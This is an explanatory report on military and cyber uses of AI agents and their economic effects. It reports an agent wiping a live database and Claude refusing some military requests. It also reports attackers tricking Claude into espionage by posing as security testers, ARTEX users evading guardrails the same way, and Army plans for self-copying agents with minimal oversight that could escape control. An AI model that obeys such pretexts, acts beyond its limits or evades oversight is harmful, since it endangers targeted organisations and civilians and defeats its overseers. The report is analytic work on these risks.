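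Technical critics disagree about how far agents can be trusted with such work. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so some tasks are too complex for it to do correctly. This limit applies only to the model, and an agent can hand a hard calculation, such as the best route for twenty aircraft, to ordinary software designed for it. Sikka's argument is stronger where no such software exists, as when the model must judge whether two conflicting reports describe the same convoy. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database.

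Many offices are now building agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that keeping track of how each agent performs is a major challenge.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that problem in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. The Pentagon told GAO that it had 378 uses of AI in February. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects it had selected from different parts of the department, including some that use agents and some that recognise targets automatically.

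Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, which may only mean that the teams had looked for them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes two more worrying answers: four officials said the requirements for their projects did not follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding 2021 memorandum. Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, but monitoring matters especially for agents because their behaviour can change when someone updates the model or connects a new tool.

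The office that is supposed to help had filled only three of its ten posts in February, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share solutions between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

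Hegseth argues that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles are too slow for a race. GAO replies that responsible practices speed up adoption, because troops will use a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. Both can be right, since a year-long review of a tool that drafts travel forms wastes time, but a targeting tool that fails in its first month could make commanders refuse the next one. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had implemented neither by 22 October.

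### Venezuela and Iran

The US military has used language models in recent operations, but the public record does not establish that it used agents. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude did, which could have been summarising intercepted messages, translating documents or helping to plan the raid. These tasks would involve very different levels of reliance on the model.

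More is known about the Iran campaign. The military used Claude with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield information, to sift classified data from satellites and other surveillance. The Washington Examiner, citing the Washington Post, reports that the systems suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations and sped up the campaign. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions.

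The published accounts do not show Claude acting as an agent by choosing its own next steps or changing anything in another system. Sifting data and suggesting targets are tasks for a decision-support tool, though an agent might do them too. It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, years before it had useful language models, and GAO describes it as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video. Image recognition may have found many of the targets, with Claude organising or describing the results. Agent Network launched more than two months after the April ceasefire, although earlier versions could have been in use.

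Even a simple tool changes the work of the people who approve its suggestions. A team that had to review 300 suggested targets in a day would have less than five minutes for each, which is little time to find an error in a satellite image. Whether such a review would satisfy the law on the use of force is a separate question.

### China: plans, purchases and prototypes

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were planning for AI before modern language models existed. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers use "intelligentized warfare" to mean fighting with AI throughout surveillance, command and weapons. Much of this doctrine resembles the Pentagon's January memorandum. The doctrine shows what the PLA wants, but it is not evidence of what Chinese units have.

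Purchasing records come closer to showing what armed forces use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were important suppliers, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. A contract notice shows that a unit decided to pay for something, but not that the supplier delivered a working system or that soldiers use it.

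Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to answer questions on military subjects. They trained the resulting chatbot, ChatBIT, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was not an agent, but its developers hoped that later versions would help with planning and command decisions.

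In October 2025 Reuters described a wider set of projects. About a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Like the American savings, this figure is weak evidence because it comes from the developers, and the speed is of little use if the assessments are poor.

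Autonomous drones are more developed than agents for staff work. The Washington Examiner cites a New York Times report that autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade alarmed Pentagon officials, who judged that the United States was behind. The parade is evidence that the drones exist, but not of how well they work in combat or how much they can do without human control.

This record does not show that China is far behind. The Pentagon publicises its adoption figures to encourage staff and impress Congress, while the PLA publishes much less about deployment. The record therefore probably overstates how much agents have changed American forces, and may omit Chinese systems already in use. There is good evidence of China's intentions, purchases and prototypes, but only weak evidence about whether it has fielded agents.

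### A Brazilian design

Some countries are still deciding what military agents should be allowed to do. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology describe a system for all three of the country's armed forces. A coordinating agent would divide an officer's request among specialised agents, each with access to only a few tools and databases. Agents doing administrative work would have the most freedom. Anything that affected a weapon would need a person's approval, and the agents could suggest attacks but not carry them out.

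The design has not been built, but its test plan would fill some of the gaps in the American figures. In a simulated exercise, Braga and colleagues would measure the time saved and compare the agents' recommendations with those of experts. They would also record how long people took to approve recommendations and how often they overruled them, since very quick approvals with almost no refusals could be a sign that people were approving recommendations without properly checking them.

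### Obstacles in the data, the network and the purchasing office

An agent can only use information it can find. The supply agent that reroutes forty crates of helicopter parts needs the shipping schedule, the depot's stock records and the rules on batteries, and in a large military these often sit in separate systems with separate owners. The January memorandum gives every part of the Pentagon 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data, which a May 2021 memorandum had already required. Offices that refuse a request for data must now justify the refusal within seven days, which suggests that the obstacle is partly who controls the data and not just incompatible software.

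Combining the data also creates a security problem. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical case in which an AI system can read maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment status and deployment plans. Each source is properly protected, but if someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system's answer lists weak points that no single document contained, and an enemy who gained access to the system could get the same list.

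Large commercial models normally run in data centres, so a unit may also lose its agents if an enemy jams its communications, just when it most needs them. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the military should use models that units control themselves and should test how agents perform when cut off from their commanders. Nichols's evidence includes a hobby system of dozens of agents running on six graphics cards in a basement. This shows that local agents can do small jobs, but not that they would survive combat. Local models also have less computing power, so units that use them might have to accept weaker performance.

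Nichols also warns against treating an agent's time horizon as proof that it is qualified. In METR's task results, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Nichols would instead certify agents task by task.

The memorandum's purchasing rules call for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not in law. But changing the model inside an agent can change how the agent behaves. If a unit needs two months to test a targeting agent, it can meet a 30-day schedule only by skipping part of the test or replacing the model before the test ends. The 30-day schedule is probably fine for a tool that drafts letters.

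The Pentagon is also poorly placed to learn from its AI purchases. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that federal agencies collect and apply lessons from buying AI. The Pentagon is one of the agencies whose internal policies prevent this, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One office could therefore repeat a contracting mistake that another has already made.

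### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also limit what its model may do. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract that July. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

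The January memorandum then generalized the Pentagon's position, calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and requiring "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 4 March 2026, after negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

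The Pentagon's main concern is predictability. A commander needs to know that an agent will carry out a lawful task, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. It also mentions a disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation, which it does not name.

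Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says that Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use and that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. By that reasoning, the restriction on such weapons protects commanders from depending on an unreliable tool.

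The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because contract terms forbid uses, while refusals come from how the developer trained the model. An "any lawful use" clause removes the contractual bans but does not necessarily stop the refusals, and no clause prevents ordinary mistakes. A replacement model may refuse different requests or fail at different tasks, and a unit will find this out only by testing it.

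Excluding Anthropic also had a downside, because Claude had been the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network and the designation came as the war with Iran was beginning. By 1 May the Pentagon had reached agreements for classified work with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Michael said the department had learned that relying on any one partner was irresponsible. The memorandum's requirement for systems with replaceable parts should make the next change of supplier easier, but each unit will still have to retest the agents it built on the old model.

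Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government under the law that defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage government systems. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

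On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other, broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to block tasks the department considered lawful and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems but does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

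On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach almost any government contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

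## How do agents change attack and defence in cyberspace?

The public record does not establish that US forces used agents in Venezuela or Iran, but hackers do use them. On 30 November 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure, but gave no number (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). CISA added that the attackers' methods and the flaws they exploit have not changed, but agents let them work faster and reach more organisations.

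### Why the work suits agents

An agent can attack or defend a network without needing people to do physical work, because the whole job takes place on computers, whereas a supply agent can book an aircraft but needs people to load it. A cyber agent can also quickly check whether a step has worked, such as whether a password opens an account. This feedback lets it correct mistakes as it goes and, as with programming, makes the model easier to train.

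Network traffic is also easier for software to interpret than the physical world. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that this traffic follows strict formats and carries its own labels, while a weapon on a battlefield must interpret ambiguous sensor readings. Defenders also benefit from agents. Defensive work consists of constant monitoring and long chains of small decisions across many tools, and the world is short of nearly four million people to do it, according to Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*.

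Copying an agent costs little, so a small-town water company can no longer count on being too obscure for skilled attackers to bother with. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that such attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else mostly faced crude automated scans. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Roth says agents make it practical to comb through any organisation's forgotten websites and old software.

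### What the tests measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. Across all ten, it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. This implies that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, more than half the total.

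A later version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment.

Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a careful organisation. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say how it would perform against good defences.

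AISI also estimates time horizons from a separate set of shorter security tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The size of the jump is uncertain because, as in METR's tests, the tasks were too easy to measure the models' limits. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six on every attempt.

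On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities and a first for one of its models. Under the 2025 version of that scheme, one way a model can qualify is by being able to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. If OpenAI is right, Astra can threaten the kind of well-defended target that AISI's simulations leave out. But the rating is the company's own judgement, and a developer may choose a high rating as a precaution.

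### Agents in real attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had convinced Claude that it was taking part in legitimate security testing, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025).

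Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in only a handful of times per intrusion, to make high-level decisions. If the attackers' time had been the only limit, handing over that much work would have let them run five to ten times as many intrusions. But the share of the work is a poor measure of control, because the few decisions that people kept, such as whom to attack, may have mattered most.

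Only a few of the intrusions in the GTG-1002 campaign succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords. The campaign is therefore better evidence that agents can increase the scale of an attack than that they can defeat strong defences.

Outsiders questioned other parts of the account. Anthropic blamed the Chinese government "with high confidence", but China's embassy called this "unfounded speculation", and independent agencies had not confirmed the claim when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attack and asked how the company had discovered it, how it had identified the group and which agencies were among the targets. Anthropic's records of its own product should show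 fairly well what Claude did, but they are weaker evidence of who gave the orders.

A year later, attackers had less need to trick an American company's model. ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026, runs agents on whichever language model the user connects to it. Its developer says it was meant for authorised security testing. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected inexpensive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed no obvious guardrails when users described the work as testing. These open-weight models were good enough for the attacks, although such models trail the best closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intruders gained privileged access to a network within three hours of first targeting it. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information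 about some 67,000 people.

The security company CrowdStrike claims that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). That would be almost 13 a day. GTG-1002 had only a few successes, although the companies reporting on the two groups may count breaches differently.

In December the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX in breaches of systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system was unclassified, that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained especially sensitive information, and that the FBI's public alert about ARTEX did not mention these breaches. China denies involvement.

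### Army Cyber Command's agents

The US government wants agents for attack as well as defence. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, it promises to use them to "securely scale network defense and disruption", as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes. US Cyber Command received its first dedicated AI funding the same year, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). More is known about the work of Army Cyber Command, which protects the Army's part of the Pentagon network and also carries out attacks.

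The command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of eight to ten people, in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or network analyst. The first agent took about 45 days to build. By August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Pentagon's network for threats every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said it had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost. Its agents may therefore be less capable than the ones AISI tested.

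Eubank said in October that all of the agents' work had a human in the loop. He also said that each machine team "checks in with the human team daily", according to MeriTalk (2026). A daily review is looser than approving every action in advance, so it is unclear how much the agents do before a person reviews it. Eubank plans to relax the limits step by step, and says no agent has strayed outside them so far. The command has described the agents' jobs in some detail, but has not said publicly how many intruders they have found or how many mistakes people have corrected.

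The Army already uses an AI system called Panoptic Junction to spot suspicious activity. Project Griffin is meant to add agents that act on what such systems find. They would start with seven kinds of response, from temporarily blocking traffic to repairing flaws. Administrators would set how confident an agent must be before it acts. They would also have an "undo" function, a record of every action and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026).

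The confidence setting matters because even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says Panoptic Junction detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, but that figure does not include false alarms. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. The system would catch 90 of the hostile events, but if it also wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, or 11 for every real attack it caught. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm, but an agent that responded to each one would repeatedly cut soldiers off from the network during legitimate work.

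Griffin drew 108 proposals in a week, and Pugh expected to announce two contracts on 16 October. The Army had not yet decided which actions to let the agents take, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The Army also worries that the agents could become targets.

On 19 October 2026 The Intercept revealed an offensive programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, based on documents that the US Army had circulated to possible contractors. The documents describe agents that would enter an enemy network, find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices, disable or delete the targets, and then erase themselves. One project page says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

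The documents show what the Army wants, but not that it has a working weapon. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* places the programme at an early prototype stage. The technology site KultureGeek reports in *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026) that the Army chose one candidate from 65 proposals on 8 October. The site found no sign of a deployed tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including how it would prevent unintended damage.

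The design would be hard to reconcile with the supervision Eubank describes for Task Force Lexington. The agents are supposed to contact the Army as little as possible to avoid detection, and a commander who hears almost nothing from an agent can neither approve its steps nor stop it. Operators could set conditions in advance for what an agent attacks and where, but these would work only if someone had foreseen the situations the agent would meet.

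### Does offence gain first?

Attackers have a clear advantage in adopting agents early because they can tolerate failure, which makes an unreliable agent useful to them sooner than to defenders. If nine out of ten intrusions fail, the tenth may still make all ten worthwhile. A defender's agent that makes one bad decision in ten, however, could shut down a hospital's records or a payroll system.

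Defenders' organisations also act more slowly than attackers. Roth says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords and other credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that had briefed more than 800 security chiefs, considers organisational gaps the hardest to close. It points to approval chains that require a person's signature and purchasing rules that stop a company from adopting a new defence within two to four weeks.

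Attackers and defenders are in a similar race over software flaws. When a supplier publishes a security update, it also helps attackers work out what was wrong. Suppose a hospital installs updates after 20 days. If attackers need 30 days to develop an attack from the update, the hospital is protected in time. If agents cut that to two days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days. Installing updates within five days would reduce the exposure to three days.

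Attacks on previously unknown flaws appear to be becoming more frequent. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 22 in August 2026, according to Fakti's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*. August may have been an unusual month, and the count does not show how many of the attacks involved agents.

Defenders can also use agents to find flaws, and AISI says they have reported significant advances in doing so. Defenders know their own systems, can often inspect the code, and may get the best tools first. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Once a defender repairs a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, however many agents they have.

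However, once an agent finds a flaw, someone still has to write the fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, some of which cannot be switched off. If agents find 500 flaws in a week and the staff can safely repair 50, the other 450 remain open, and the list of them becomes worth stealing. But officials and security organisations have warned that rushed fixes could cause outages, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

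There is less evidence on how well agents defend than on how well they attack. The Army reports how often Panoptic Junction detects threats, but there were no results to report from Griffin in October. Anthropic says Claude was central to analysing the data from GTG-1002. This helped after the attack, but it does not show that an agent can stop an attack in progress. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which would allow a fairer comparison between attack and defence.

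The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that agents help attackers before they help defenders. Agents have already helped attackers against organisations with unrepaired flaws and neglected systems, but there is little public evidence that they have shifted the balance against well-defended networks. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, and Ireland's cyber security agency expects agents that favour speed over stealth to trigger decoys. Older precautions such as prompt updates, stronger login checks and networks divided into sections still help. Attackers may lose some of their lead as defenders let software respond without waiting for a signature, although stealthier agents would restore some of it.

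### The danger to civilian infrastructure

Dubber and Lazar argue that military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, even if the agents are no more intelligent than people. They start from the observation that AI tools can already help with nearly every stage of a cyberattack. In 2025 the tools were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network, but Dubber and Lazar expected this to improve as agents became able to handle longer tasks.

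States would have reason to use such agents against electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these services is a way to coerce an opponent. A weaker state might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

If an agent that can copy itself escaped human control, it would be much harder to contain than a physical weapon. A runaway drone eventually runs out of fuel, but defenders could never be sure that they had found the last copy of the software. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how agents have already attacked a real company without human guidance.

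Dubber and Lazar consider three objections, one of which is that agents are too fragile to operate for long without people, especially when an enemy tries to mislead them. They reply that software can do enormous damage without being clever. The self-spreading programs WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017, although neither could adapt to the systems it encountered. This is a good reason to think a fragile agent could still do harm, but it does not show that an agent could survive for months while defenders hunted it, which the worst outcome requires.

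The next objection is that large AI models would be easy to spot as they moved between computers. Dubber and Lazar point to past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data that went unnoticed, and argue that full copies would be needed only where there was spare computing power. But they accept that a model spread across distant machines would run slowly and be hard to coordinate. They expect engineers to overcome this within a few years, but there was no public evidence in 2025 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

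Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on these cyber weapons would work, because states can build them cheaply and in secret, and inspectors cannot examine one without learning the flaws it exploits. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent. These are strong reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but governments could still negotiate narrower limits, such as keeping self-copying agents away from power grids.

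ECHOTRIBBLE makes part of the argument less hypothetical, because the Army's documents call for agents that copy themselves and work with little oversight. They also call for the agents to erase themselves, which would reduce the danger if it worked every time. An agent could still harm civilians while following its instructions exactly. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked The Intercept what would happen if an enemy ran its operations from inside an American water utility. An agent sent after that enemy might take down the utility as well.

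Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups, fund research on disabling the agents, and separate the networks of essential services so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. They also recommend manual controls and paper backups. A water company that can run its pumps by hand could keep supplying water while engineers clean its computers after an attack by a military agent or an ordinary criminal.

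## How could agents raise a country's output, and what do the figures show so far?

Agents could raise a country's output by letting people produce more with the same labour and equipment. So far, software developers write far more code with AI than without it, but most companies report no effect on profits, and economists disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young people.

### Adding up the savings

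Economists often start from a *task-based model*, which treats the economy as a long list of tasks, from checking invoices to welding hulls. Agents make some of these tasks cheaper and leave the rest alone. The gain for the whole economy is then roughly:

gain ≈ (affected tasks' share of all costs) × (average saving on those tasks)

If organisations use agents for 5% of all tasks, measured by cost, and save 30% on them, the gain is about 1.5%. Of every $100 spent on production, $5 goes on those tasks, and agents cut that to $3.50, so the same output costs $98.50.

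Both numbers are easy to overstate. The 5% should include only the tasks for which organisations actually use agents, not every task an agent could attempt. The 30% should be what remains after paying for the agents and the people who check their work. If checking used up a third of the saving, the gain would fall to 1%.

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he combined existing estimates of which tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it saves on each to calculate a limit on the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). The first draft put that limit at 0.71% over ten years, according to Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A later version of the working paper lowered it to 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year.

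Acemoglu suspected that even 0.66% was too high, because early studies had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, whereas many others depend on context and have no objective measure of success. METR's later results on judgement support that distinction. But when Acemoglu wrote the first draft, the best models could manage only tasks that take a person minutes, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest, though the formula is still useful with newer numbers.

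### A single saving or a continuing one

Acemoglu's formula counts a one-time fall in costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026) also divide the economy into tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a paper they label "very preliminary". In their model, however, the benefit of automating a task keeps growing, because machines improve faster than people. They calculate that the productivity of machines and other capital has risen at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general improvements combined.

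If agents took over 5% of tasks by cost and then improved five percentage points a year faster than the people they replaced, they would at first add 0.25 percentage points to annual growth (0.05 × 5). Over ten years, that could raise output by about 2.5%, on top of the initial saving.

Agents might also speed up research, which would raise productivity in tasks that no agent performs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, and argues that productivity growth could double just from more scientific fields relying on large amounts of computing. If growth rose from 1% to 2% a year, productivity after ten years would be about 10% higher than otherwise, a gain about 15 times Acemoglu's limit. That would require faster progress across many fields, not only in software.

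Low and high forecasts therefore differ mainly in whether they assume AI cuts the cost of today's tasks once or keeps speeding up technological progress. Jones and Tonetti take the second view but still argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve least, hold back growth.

### Why the slow part sets the limit

Weak links matter because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. For example, a building permit might take 20 working days, with ten for staff to read the application and draft a decision, and ten for a site inspection and a committee. An agent that read and drafted ten times faster would cut that part to one day, but the permit would still take 11 days. Even if the agent did that part instantly, the permit would take ten days.

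To write this as a formula, let the whole job take one unit of time. Agents speed up a share f of it by a factor of s, so that part now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, and the job as a whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If half the work is automated, the whole job can go at most twice as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up in other cases.

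| Share of the work that agents do | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

In the top row, a model that worked instantly would barely beat one that worked ten times as fast as a person. An organisation at that stage would gain much more by widening the range of work its agents can do than by buying a faster model.

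The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that f can change. The permit office could let agents assess photographs in place of most site visits, and let them approve simple extensions instead of sending these to the committee. If agents took over six of the remaining ten days' work this way, f would rise from 50% to 80% and the maximum speed-up from two to five. Agents could also take on tasks that nobody had time for before, such as comparing every application with flood records. That would improve the decisions without making permits arrive sooner. The formula doesn't capture this kind of gain because it only measures how fast the same work gets done.

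Reorganisation can also lower f, because people take on the new task of checking the agent's drafts. Which effect is larger depends on the job, and the best data come from software companies.

### Doubling output at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds those changes to the product.

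Average output rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the increase built up over months of use.

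The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. The simplest method gives an average gain of 42% over all the months of use. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. The researchers argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also call their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on the tools' budget. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

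The extra work fell to reviewers. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. In the formula's terms, the company raised f by giving agents part of the reviewing, which had been the bottleneck.

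That could have let more bad code through. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but a flaw in security or design may take years to surface. The gains were much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). A tax authority with a 30-year-old payments system would probably see results closer to the lower figure.

### More code, but few extra releases

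A pull request is only a step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The figures below compare output with and without AI for developers who used all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

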